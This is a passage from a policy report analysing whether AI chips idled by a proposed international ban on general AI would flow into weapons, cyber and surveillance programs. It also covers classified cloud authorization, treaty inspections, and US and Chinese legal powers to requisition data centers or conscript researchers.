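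Experience in biology also suggests that more compute would not help specialized AI much by itself. Epoch AI finds that progress there seems limited more by the amount and quality of data than by compute. The main public collection of protein structures has grown only from about 140,000 in 2018 to roughly 240,000, but Couteiral doubts that data is the real obstacle, given how much money the leading companies have. He does not blame a lack of chips either, since training AlphaFold 2 cost so little. A defense program might likewise have plenty of chips but not enough good examples or good ideas.

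Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* offers weaker evidence. It reports that language and image generation have dominated large-scale training since 2021, despite earlier breakthroughs in game-playing. Companies with a lot of compute evidently found better uses for it than self-play. But they wanted products to sell, and an army might value a better simulated opponent more than they did.

A shortage of data seems least likely to limit surveillance, because the cameras already exist and CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* explains that companies can gain access to huge collections of government data when they win public contracts. Staff could be a tighter limit. If 100 million cameras each produced one alert a month, police would receive more than 3 million alerts a day. To reduce the work, a government could have another model rank the alerts, or it could store descriptions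 of everything the cameras see and search them only when it wants to find someone. The second approach needs very few people and could use almost any number of chips.

Cyber agencies would have more trouble. If the million copies in the earlier example each reported one possible flaw a day, and an analyst could check 20 a day, an agency would need 50,000 analysts. Models could do much of the checking, which would use more chips, but people would still have to decide which flaws to exploit and accept responsibility if an attack spread.

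Cheap chips would also attract civilian customers, who would not have to wait for a defense budget. So even if lower prices greatly increased total demand for computing, defense programs might account for only a small part of the increase.

### How much each kind of work could take

The table adds up the examples for each kind of work and compares them with the compute that the MIRI draft might idle. The weapons figure assumes that the 1,000 research projects, the weekly retraining and the combat simulations all run all year, which would require many exemptions from the treaty.

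| Kind of work | H100s in the examples | Share of idled compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Up to about 145,000 | Up to 5% |
| Cyber operations | 20,000 to 200,000 | About 0.5% to 6% |
| Surveillance | 2,000 to 12 million | Almost none to more than all of it |

Specialized weapons seem to need too little compute to absorb the chips idled by a general-AI ban. A military could do several times as much training as it does now and still leave most of those chips unused, and its drones need a different kind of chip.

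Cyber operations could probably use more compute than they do now, especially to search for software flaws. But an agency would struggle to direct the work of hundreds of thousands of chips, so cyber programs alone are unlikely to absorb much of a large surplus.

The claim fails for surveillance if a government wants to monitor footage from hundreds of millions of cameras closely and has the chips to do it. China has the cameras, but most of the idle chips would be American. Unless those chips were sold or rented to China, surveillance would probably use tens of thousands of them in the United States, and perhaps a few hundred thousand if agencies became much more ambitious.

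## Moving commercial data centers to classified and military work

Idled chips could analyze video and search code for American defense programs, but much of that work involves secret data, which the Pentagon does not allow in an ordinary commercial data center. Someone would first have to convert the building or move the chips to one that already qualifies.

### Getting permission to hold military data

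Suppose a cloud company has a hall with 20,000 H100s, and the AI laboratory that rented them stops training. The company needs a contract with a defense agency or one of its suppliers, or a buyer for the hall. Its next steps depend on how sensitive the data are. The Pentagon sorts data into Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. The table draws on the Defense Information Systems Agency's rulebook, *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), and Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

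| Level | Data | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-risk | Military and public customers may share the service over the internet |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified, including some data that support operations | Stronger protection against disclosure |
| 5 | Unclassified data from national security systems | The strictest civilian security standard plus extra Pentagon controls |
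| 6 | Classified up to Secret | Dedicated machines in an approved facility, connected only to the military's Secret network |
| No number | Above Secret | Cloud services approved by the intelligence agencies |

A commercial data center could do some military work almost immediately. For example, a contractor that trains a neural network on purchased drone footage for its own development may need no military authorization. Secret work is much harder. The operator would have to physically separate the machines from those of its civilian customers, disconnect them from the public internet, and restrict access to US citizens. Microsoft's Secret cloud, for instance, is run by US citizens with security clearances. The building must also be approved for classified information, a requirement that STIG Viewer (2025) lists as "high" severity.

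Physically separating defense work from commercial work is difficult when a data center is only partly idle. A laboratory may train models and serve customers in the same building, or even on the same chips at different times of day. A defense agency can't take over the idle hours of chips that serve the public the rest of the time. The laboratory would first have to clear whole halls by moving its remaining work elsewhere.

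Authorization has two steps. DISA first assesses the cloud service and grants a provisional authorization if the service is secure enough. The official responsible for a particular military system then decides whether to accept the remaining risk of running that system on the service. Because DISA authorizes services rather than buildings, a company cannot get an empty data center approved and then look for a tenant.

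Large cloud companies have an advantage in moving data centers to classified work because they already sell authorized services and own most of the world's AI chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract since December 2022. Any of them could add a converted data hall to an existing service, though the hall would still have to pass inspection. A firm that only rents out buildings would probably need to partner with one of them.

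### How long it takes and what it costs

Most published costs are for FedRAMP, the civilian government's program for checking cloud services and the basis for the Pentagon's own requirements. GAO reported in January 2024 that cost estimates ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because companies and agencies calculated them differently. According to Security Boulevard's *GAO report details FedRAMP ATO challenges and costs* (2024), 13 providers spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million each on their first authorization. Federal News Network's *New report tries to bust FedRAMP myths about cost, usage* describes an older analysis by the auditing firm Coalfire, which put the average authorization time at about six months.

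Rebuilding a hall for Secret data would cost extra and presumably take longer. Even so, the authorization fees are tiny compared with the value of the hardware. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, 20,000 H100s cost around $625 million. If they last four years, they lose more than $400,000 in value each day, or nearly $80 million in six months. Delay therefore costs far more than the fees, unless the chips can do unclassified work in the meantime.

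The company could start clearing its operators while builders work on the hall and auditors examine the service. A Secret clearance takes six or seven months on average. A company that already has a classified cloud could plausibly run its first Secret job a year after signing the contract, but that is a guess. A company starting from nothing would need longer.

### Moving the chips instead

The chips could also go to buildings designed for classified work. Microsoft runs its Secret cloud from three regions more than 500 miles apart, but neither Microsoft nor its competitors publish the number of AI chips in their classified clouds. Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, with construction starting in 2026. It plans to spread this capacity across its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud,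 which handles sensitive unclassified data. These regions are physically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power. At the same ratio, Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is several times what American defense programs seem likely to need for specialized systems, although civilian agencies would use some of the capacity. If Amazon completes its plan, the Pentagon will have little reason to convert other companies' data centers.

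A ban might even make the plan cheaper, because Amazon could fill the new buildings with chips that its AI customers no longer wanted and save much of the cost of new ones. The chips would then move to defense work, while the buildings they came from would stay empty or go to civilian customers.

### Chips for models and chips for weapons physics

Most of the work that defense programs might give these chips resembles the work the chips already do. Recognizing a vehicle, transcribing a phone call and searching code for flaws all involve running neural networks, which tolerate rough arithmetic. If one of a network's billions of numbers is off by 1%, the answer usually stays the same. Chip designers therefore use short numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, which take less memory and less circuitry to multiply.

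Simulating a nuclear explosion needs much more precision. The program divides the bomb into small cells, calculates how pressure, temperature and density change in each over a very short time, and repeats this many thousands of times. In standard 16-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because there is no room for the last digit. A simulation that lost small changes this way at every step would soon be useless. Physicists therefore mostly use 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits.

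Recent AI chips have gained a lot of speed at low precision but not at 64-bit precision. The table gives manufacturers' approximate peak speeds, excluding the speedup available for networks that contain many zeros.

| Chip | 64-bit, trillion operations per second | 8-bit, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 34, or 67 for multiplying matrices | 2,000 |
| AMD MI300A (2023) | 61, or 123 for multiplying matrices | 2,000 |
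| Nvidia B200 (2024) | About 40 | 4,500 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 1.3 | 4,500 |

The B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100 for AI but only about a twenty-fifth as fast at ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Each second, it can fetch roughly a trillion 64-bit numbers from its memory and perform little more than one operation on each. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which supply much of the compute at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have no dedicated hardware for 64-bit arithmetic. Counting idle chips in H100-equivalents, which measure 8-bit speed, therefore greatly overstates their value for weapons physics.

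A cluster of 100,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, has a theoretical 64-bit speed of 3.4 × 10^18 operations per second, compared with about 2.8 × 10^18 for El Capitan, the supercomputer at Livermore that simulates nuclear weapons. El Capitan uses MI300As, but Livermore's previous machine, Sierra, had Nvidia chips, so the laboratory's physicists know how to write code for them. An idle cluster of that size could roughly double Livermore's computing capacity, although the cluster's network might be less suited to physics.

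The laboratories still seem to want 64-bit hardware in their newest machines. Los Alamos has chosen Nvidia's Rubin chip for Mission, a classified supercomputer planned for 2027. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin returns to about 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second. It can also imitate 64-bit matrix multiplication by splitting each number into shorter pieces, multiplying the pieces and adding the results. Nvidia says this raises the rate to 200 trillion. The method works well for large matrix multiplications, but simulations spend much of their time on other calculations.

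Weapons laboratories also train neural networks to approximate parts of a simulation, so they can test thousands of designs quickly and run the full simulation only on the best ones. AI chips are good at this, but the laboratories still need precise simulations to produce the training data.

### The Unit 8200 case

A military can sometimes use commercial data centers without converting them. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* described how Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, had used Microsoft's commercial cloud, Azure. The magazine investigated with the Israeli website Local Call and the Guardian, using leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources.

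According to the investigation, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects. After the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive in 2021, Microsoft engineers helped build a segregated area within Azure that the unit could use from its own bases. The unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Sources in the unit said it had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

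Microsoft denied knowing that its customer was storing civilians' calls, and the Israeli military denied that the company had worked with it on storing or processing data at all. The military's denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own business records. Smith (2025), the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence of the Israeli defense ministry using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled the services concerned because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

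The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, more than a month before that announcement. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither the military nor Amazon commented.

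Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms the earlier findings and promises stricter reviews before the company signs national security contracts. Microsoft still sells the ministry other cloud and AI services, including translation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that neither Microsoft nor the law firm it hired looked at the stored data. The investigation therefore could not establish how the military had used Microsoft's services.

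Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, reportedly planned to move up to 70% of its data, including some top secret data, to Microsoft's Azure cloud. After a ban, an intelligence agency could similarly rent idle computing capacity without taking over a data center. American rules would not allow this for Secret data, but other countries' rules may be looser.

The case is weaker evidence that surveillance would use many idle AI chips, because the reports are mostly about storage. Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars from the unit over five years. If that came to $100 million a year, all spent on H100s at $2 an hour each, the unit could rent fewer than 6,000. One source also said that Azure was much more expensive than buying servers. Idle capacity might be cheaper, but an agency that has seen Microsoft cut off a customer has good reason to want its own machines.

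### Inspectors at military sites

The MIRI draft would make it much harder to move a cluster secretly. Article V gives governments 120 days to declare every cluster above the 16-H100 limit and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, connections and, where available, serial numbers. They must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. Approval is the default, but the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, so China could try to stop an American company from sending 20,000 chips to a Top Secret site.

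The draft's examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", so Livermore would have to declare El Capitan. Under the draft, governments should also avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computers, so that inspectors can tell more easily what the AI chips are doing. That would be difficult at Livermore, because El Capitan's MI300A chips each combine a general-purpose processor and an AI chip in one package.

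Article VII softens the inspections for such sites by letting the technical body choose different methods for different clusters, according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. A sensitive site might have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues write that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, and that this provision should make the treaty more acceptable to them. They concede that other countries might see the special treatment as unfair.

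A government could try to exploit this by declaring a civilian cluster military, mainly to keep foreign inspectors farther from a machine it might later want for secret training. The owner could also benefit if a defense contract replaced a lost tenant. The government and the owner could both prepare while the treaty is being negotiated, because the 120 days begin only when it takes effect.

But a cluster that used to train frontier models would still face closer monitoring after being relabeled as military, and any owner, including an army, would have to switch it off if inspectors could not confirm that it was obeying the rules. The other side could also see a sudden growth in military sites in the first register, and could ask for an inspection or refuse to approve transfers.

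The technical body could offer a sensitive site fewer visits if the site accepted tighter limits on its hardware. The draft allows limits on chips' speed, their numerical precision and the connections between them. A site that analyzes video could accept slow connections. Slow connections would ruin a weapons laboratory's nuclear simulations, in which neighboring cells constantly exchange results, but the laboratory could accept a ban on low-precision arithmetic.

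Such a ban would slow training without preventing it. El Capitan has reached 1.8 × 10^18 64-bit operations per second in a standard test. If it could train a network at that speed, it would pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than a week. Inspectors would still need to confirm that Livermore was simulating bombs, and to do so without learning how the bombs work.

### Three earlier cases of idle hardware

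When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, it had close to half of the world's mining capacity. Mining machines can do only one kind of calculation, so their owners could not use them for anything else. Many shipped them to the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries where mining was legal. The world's mining capacity fell by about half but recovered by the end of the year. Estimates from Cambridge University suggest that some miners also stayed in China and hid, because the country had about a fifth of world capacity again by that autumn.

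A ban on general AI in one country could similarly send chips abroad to continue the same work. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent this through worldwide membership and a presumption against sales to countries outside the treaty. A frontier laboratory would also be harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine, whose machines barely need to communicate and so can be spread among many small buildings.

Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer comparison because its miners mostly used graphics chips that could do other things. In September 2022 it switched to a system that needs no mining, which idled perhaps ten million graphics cards at once. Many miners moved to smaller cryptocurrencies, but the influx soon pushed earnings below the cost of electricity. Others sold their cards to gamers or stopped mining.

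Only a few mining companies moved successfully into renting out computing for AI. CoreWeave, the best known, had begun before Ethereum ended mining, and it grew mainly by buying new data center chips. The old mining cards had too little memory and connections too slow to run large models well. Idle AI chips would have better prospects because they already run the models customers want. Nobody seems to have counted how many of Ethereum's cards went to armed forces, but the cards' main destinations were civilian.

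Of the three cases, only that of the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* involved a treaty directing hardware to a new military use. American shipyards were building them when the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. The treaty required the United States to stop building its six battlecruisers but let it complete two as aircraft carriers. The United States scrapped the other four. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service at the end of 1927, more than five years after the signing, and became two of the navy's most important ships.

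The converted carriers were warships from the start, so their conversion is weak evidence about whether civilian hardware would become military. It is more useful as an example of how a treaty can control relabeling. The negotiators limited the number of conversions, the size of each carrier and the guns it could carry. An AI treaty could likewise name the sites that qualify for lighter inspection and cap their total computing capacity, which the MIRI draft does not do. Such a cap would need precise wording. The naval treaty limited each converted carrier to 33,000 tons, but the United States used a clause about protecting older ships from air and submarine attack to justify another 3,000 tons on each.

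## State powers to take over idle data centers and direct researchers

If owners of idle data centers preferred civilian tenants, or too few researchers volunteered for defense work, a government could try to compel them. Under American law, the government can demand the use of property or take ownership of it if it pays, but outside the armed forces it can rarely force anyone to do a particular job. Chinese law gives the state wider powers over both property and people.

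### Priority orders

The main American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA). Title I lets the president require companies to accept national defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. Suppose a military contractor wants 20,000 H100s that a cloud company has promised to a drug developer. Under Commerce Department rules, the contractor can give its order a priority rating. The cloud company then normally has to accept the order and fill it first, at its usual price. The act protects the company if the drug developer sues over the delay. Anyone who deliberately disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to a year.

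The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 such orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. Levin (2025) explained in congressional testimony that Congress has broadened the act's definition of national defense over time. A president would therefore have little trouble fitting cyber operations or drone software into it.

Title I also allows allocation, a stronger power that could let officials tell a cloud company to reserve a tenth of its chips for military orders that nobody has placed yet. Governments have rarely used this power, though the Trump administration did in 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military could not otherwise get it without causing appreciable hardship. It would be hard to justify finding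 that AI chips are scarce while millions of them stood idle.

The act does not clearly cover everything a defense program might want. A supplier can refuse an order for a service it doesn't provide, so an ordinary cloud company might not have to rebuild a data hall to handle Secret data. A supplier can also refuse to hand over something it keeps only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A laboratory that owns its training cluster might rely on this rule, but a cloud company could not, nor could xAI, which has rented out Colossus 1.

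It is also unclear whether the government can use the act to change a product. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to obtain Claude without the company's restrictions. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that the government had never used it to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company provide a product it considered unsafe. A court would probably accept an order for idle compute more readily, because renting out chips is a much more ordinary service than removing a model's safeguards.

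### When the act expires

Most of the act is temporary. After a lapse in October and November 2025, Congress extended it to January 2026 and then to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry date to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that in early December Congress still had not agreed on what would follow the stopgap.

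A longer renewal might narrow the president's powers. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the act to 2031. The bill would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This limit may be weaker than it appears, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and usually have dozens in force. According to the bill text from the U.S. Congress, the bill would also limit control over the civilian distribution of a material to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days.

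In June, Hill's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed another route, extending the existing act to 2031 through the annual defense authorization bill. That bill's future was uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

Some powers would survive a lapse of the Defense Production Act. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists several permanent provisions, including those on voluntary agreements among companies and protection from lawsuits. When the act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, the first President Bush instead used two older laws that let a president place compulsory orders for military goods and take over a plant whose owner refuses. One of these laws applies only when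 war has begun or is imminent. Both are written for factories, so it is unclear whether a court would apply them to a data center that produces analysis of drone footage.

### Taking property with compensation

Priority orders leave the chips with their owner. The original DPA also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

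The government can still take property under other laws. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation", normally the market price, when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest using this power to bring scattered chips into monitored sites. To take a data center's land and buildings, the government can file a declaration in court, deposit its estimate of the price, and become the owner immediately. The court settles the final price later.

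The chips are harder to take over legally because they are movable, and the general laws on taking property mainly concern land and buildings. Lawyers could argue for years about whether removable servers are part of a building. Another law lets the president take control of communications facilities during a war or threat of war, but whether it covers AI data centers is also untested. Congress could settle the matter in the law implementing the treaty, which the United States would need anyway to restrict private companies. That law could allow the government to take chips to consolidate them but forbid their transfer to defense programs.

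A president who acted without such a law could lose in court. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The DPA's requisition title was still in force, but his government considered its procedures too slow and had not followed them. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. The case is a serious obstacle to a sudden seizure of data centers in peacetime, though courts might be more lenient with a president who could point to an ambiguous statute.

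Compensation can also exceed the rent. In 1942 the US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes and kept it for more than three years. The laundry had no other plant, so it lost its customers. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the Army had to pay for that loss. A cloud company whose customers left during a military takeover could make the same argument. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their data centers, so a government that took over one in use could owe money to both the owner and the laboratory renting it.

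The price of idle chips would probably fall after a ban. If the government then took the chips over, their owners might claim the pre-ban price, arguing that the government had caused the fall. Courts accept a similar argument when the government takes land for a project that has itself changed the land's value, but it is doubtful that a ban on training would count as such a project. The ban itself would probably not require compensation, at least if owners could still use their chips for inference.

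### Renting or buying instead

Requisition would save little money, since the government would have to pay roughly the market price anyway. Its main advantages are speed and the ability to override an owner's refusal, and neither matters much if dozens of owners are looking for tenants.

American defense programs might use around 400,000 H100s if they ran the more ambitious weapons, cyber and surveillance examples at the same time. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them all for a year would cost about $7 billion, or about 3% of what the Senate bill provides for military research, development and testing. Classified work would cost more because it needs separate buildings and cleared staff, but requisition would not remove those costs.

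The Pentagon could also buy the idle hardware. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That would pay for about 1.5 million H100s at 2025 prices if none of it went to buildings or power, and secondhand chips from a closed training site should be cheaper. The funding depends on the reconciliation bill, which by early December had little prospect of passing.

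Requisition could become more tempting to a president whose budget had stalled. When the government takes property and the owner wins compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, a permanent fund usually pays, so Congress does not have to vote the money first. The president could try to take the chips immediately and leave the courts to decide the compensation years later. But the taking would need a legal basis, and Congress would surely object to losing control of several billion dollars a year.

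A priority order would be more useful if the chips did not stay idle for long. If civilian customers filled the former training clusters within a year or two of a ban, a defense agency that wanted 20,000 chips at short notice would have to outbid them or use a priority order to get ahead of them. The order would then move some compute into defense, but it would take that compute from paying civilian users rather than from a surplus created by the ban.

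Recent uses of the DPA have also favored money and agreements. In June 2026, as the Iran war strained missile stocks, Trump used the act to let arms makers coordinate through voluntary agreements, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. In October he used it to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the act's programs for fiscal year 2027, more than double the roughly $13.1 billion in appropriations since 2020 counted by the Congressional Research Service.

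Missiles and oil are imperfect comparisons for idle data centers, because seizing a factory does not add the production lines it lacks. A data center full of idle chips is ready to use, which makes it more attractive to seize, though it is also easier to rent.

### What the government can require of people

The DPA gives the government no comparable power over researchers. Officials can order a company to serve the Pentagon first, but the act excludes employment contracts from these priority orders, so an engineer who dislikes the order can resign. The act also allows a pool of industry executives whom the government could call into service in an emergency, but they have to volunteer.

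The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that a military draft does not violate it. To force researchers into defense work, the government would therefore have to do so through the armed forces, starting with reservists.

| Legal situation | Reservists the president can call up | Maximum service |
|---|---|---|
| A named military mission, without a national emergency | 200,000 | 365 days |
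| National emergency declared by the president | 1 million | 24 months |
| War or emergency declared by Congress | All | The war or emergency plus six months |

The emergency that President George W. Bush declared after the September 2001 attacks kept the second power available for more than two decades. But the call-up would bring in very few frontier researchers. About a million Americans, out of a workforce of around 170 million, are in the parts of the reserves that the president can most easily call up. If AI researchers had joined at the same rate, a group of 12,000 would include about 70 reservists. The real number is probably lower, because so many of the researchers grew up abroad. The president could also call up the technology executives whom the Army has commissioned as part-time advisers, but they would add very few people.

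A draft could reach more people, but it would require a new law because Congress let the authority to draft anyone expire in 1973. Men still have to register between the ages of 18 and 25, including green-card holders, but women and people on temporary work or student visas do not. Existing plans would take 20-year-olds first, and most people with a doctorate are older than 25. An ordinary draft would therefore miss most of the people who build frontier models.

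### Drafting by skill

Congress could draft specialists, as it did in 1950, when it made doctors liable to the draft up to the age of 50 because the Korean War had left the armed forces short of them. The Selective Service System, which would run any new draft, still has a plan for calling up men and women in more than 60 health care occupations. A list of AI occupations would be easy to add to such a plan, although "machine learning engineer" is harder to define than "surgeon" because the job doesn't require a license.

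The American government has seriously considered drafting people for their cyber skills but has not adopted the idea. In 2016 Congress created a commission on military, national and public service and asked it to consider a draft for critical skills, such as cyber, languages and medicine, without regard to age or sex. In its 2020 report, the commission favored recruiting a reserve of volunteers with such skills.

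A draft can supply staff for a technical program. During the Second World War, the US Army found scientists and engineers among its recruits and sent many of them to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. By 1945 roughly 1,800 of these soldiers worked at Los Alamos. Many were graduate students or technicians who would otherwise have been sent to ordinary units, so bomb research was a comparatively good assignment. Conscription would be less appealing to an AI researcher who could otherwise take a job at a drug company.

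A draft could compel some researchers who object to autonomous weapons, because American law recognizes conscientious objectors only if they oppose all war. The RAND survey suggests that few engineers are pacifists, so few would qualify. A draft could also bring in green-card holders whom a defense program could not normally clear for classified work.

A state can make a conscripted researcher turn up more easily than it can make her do good work. A manager can check whether a soldier has dug a trench but may not be able to tell whether an experiment failed through bad luck or lack of effort. Compulsion can still work. Andrei Tupolev and other Soviet aircraft designers developed the successful Tu-2 bomber while they were prisoners, though under threats that no democracy could make. Israel staffs much of Unit 8200 with conscripts, but it selects them as teenagers, trains them and gives them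 experience that technology companies value. Neither case closely resembles drafting a 35-year-old who already has a career.

### Limits on publishing and leaving

A government can stop researchers from doing things more easily than it can make them work. It might forbid them to publish a training method, share it with a foreign colleague or take a job abroad. Such limits would help enforce a ban but would not put anyone into a weapons program.

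American officials already have some of these powers. They can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, even if the government didn't fund any of the work, and several thousand of these orders are in force. Export controls restrict the sharing of some technical information with foreigners. But the First Amendment makes it hard to block publication in advance. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary order against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when other publications printed similar information.

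The government can also restrict travel in individual cases. In 1981 the Supreme Court allowed it to revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents. A travel ban on everyone who had worked at OpenAI would be much harder to defend.

A government can stop researchers from leaving without putting their skills to use. After the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen lost his security clearance, officials kept him in the United States for five years because they feared what he knew. During that time he taught at the California Institute of Technology and did no classified missile work. The United States delayed China's use of his knowledge but gained little from it.

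Still, limits on leaving the country could lead slightly more researchers to take defense jobs, because foreign employers could no longer compete for them. The effect would be small in the United States, where domestic civilian companies would probably make most of the offers.

### China's powers

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, which took effect in 2010, allows requisition when the country mobilizes and its stored supplies are not enough. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, can decide to mobilize all or part of the country, even without a war, when its sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. A 2020 revision of a related law added "development interests" to the reasons for mobilizing. No independent court could rule that the threat was too small to justify the decision.

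After that decision, officials could requisition a private company's data center, because the law covers facilities and equipment used for production or services. The company would have to comply, and the state should return the property after use and compensate the owner for damage or loss of value. The law exempts homes, household necessities and welfare institutions, but not technology companies.

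The same law makes men from 18 to 60 and women from 18 to 55 liable for "national defense service", with some exemptions. This service includes supporting military operations, preventing or relieving the damage of war, and helping to keep order. Officials could plausibly count maintaining a military computing cluster as support. It is less clear that they could assign a researcher to years of weapons development, because that doesn't resemble the temporary wartime tasks the law describes.

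China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies even without a mobilization. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. If an intelligence agency asked an AI company to search a collection of recordings, for example, the company would find it hard to refuse in practice. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty is unlimited, since Article 7 refers to other laws for its details. Having to help with a request is also different from having to change careers. Another article lets intelligence officers use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and requires them to pay.

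Press reports document travel limits better than published rules do. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people the limits affected. The apparent purpose was to protect technology and keep people from being hired or detained abroad, not to move them into military work.

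China may also need compulsion less than its laws suggest. Because military AI has more bidders than contracts, a ministry that wanted an idled researcher could fund a project at her university. Requisition would matter more for chips, because export controls make it hard for Chinese buyers to get the best ones. But the state could requisition only chips that were in the country, and most of the compute that a ban would idle is American.

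### Whether compulsion drives talent away

Russia in 2022 is the usual example of a state that lost technology workers through coercion. An industry association estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 of them had left the country by late March, a month after the invasion of Ukraine. In December the minister for digital development, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 had left that year, around a tenth of the staff of IT companies.

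*Digital traces of brain drain* (Johannes Wachs, 2023) found a similar proportion by another method, using profiles on GitHub, a website for sharing code. By November 2022, 11.1% of Russian developers had changed the country in their profiles, compared with 2.8% in similar countries nearby. Those who left were more active and better connected than those who stayed. That difference matters for AI, where a few hundred people may be critical. But many GitHub users give no location or don't update it, and profiles don't show why people moved.

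Most of these people were not leaving to avoid being drafted for their specialist skills. Many left before Russia announced its partial mobilization in September 2022, and the defense ministry exempted many IT workers from it within days. Other reasons for leaving included the war, political repression, sanctions and foreign employers moving their staff abroad, and the figures don't separate these causes.

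Shadayev said that about 80% of those who had left the country still worked for Russian companies. If so, employers had lost about 20,000 people, or 2% of the workforce. But he had reason to minimize the damage, and people can't work on a secret weapons project from Georgia or Cyprus. Defense programs could therefore have lost closer to a tenth of the people they might have hired.

The Russian case makes it plausible that a draft of AI researchers would cause some of the best to leave, especially if the government announced it months in advance, but we can't use it to estimate what share would leave the United States. Foreign nationals could leave most easily, but American defense programs could use few of them anyway. A worldwide ban would also remove one of the main reasons to move, since no foreign laboratory could lawfully offer frontier research. If some countries stayed outside the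 treaty, though, a draft could send researchers there.

### Whether states would use these powers after a ban

One reason to expect idled compute to flow into defense programs is that enforcing the ban would give governments more control over it. To enforce the MIRI draft treaty, governments would have to locate large clusters and move many chips into declared sites. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence and law enforcement agencies to do this together, using supply chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. A government would then know where the chips were and might already own some of them. It could assign some to the armed forces much more easily than it could seize chips from private companies. A serious military crisis would further weaken political resistance.

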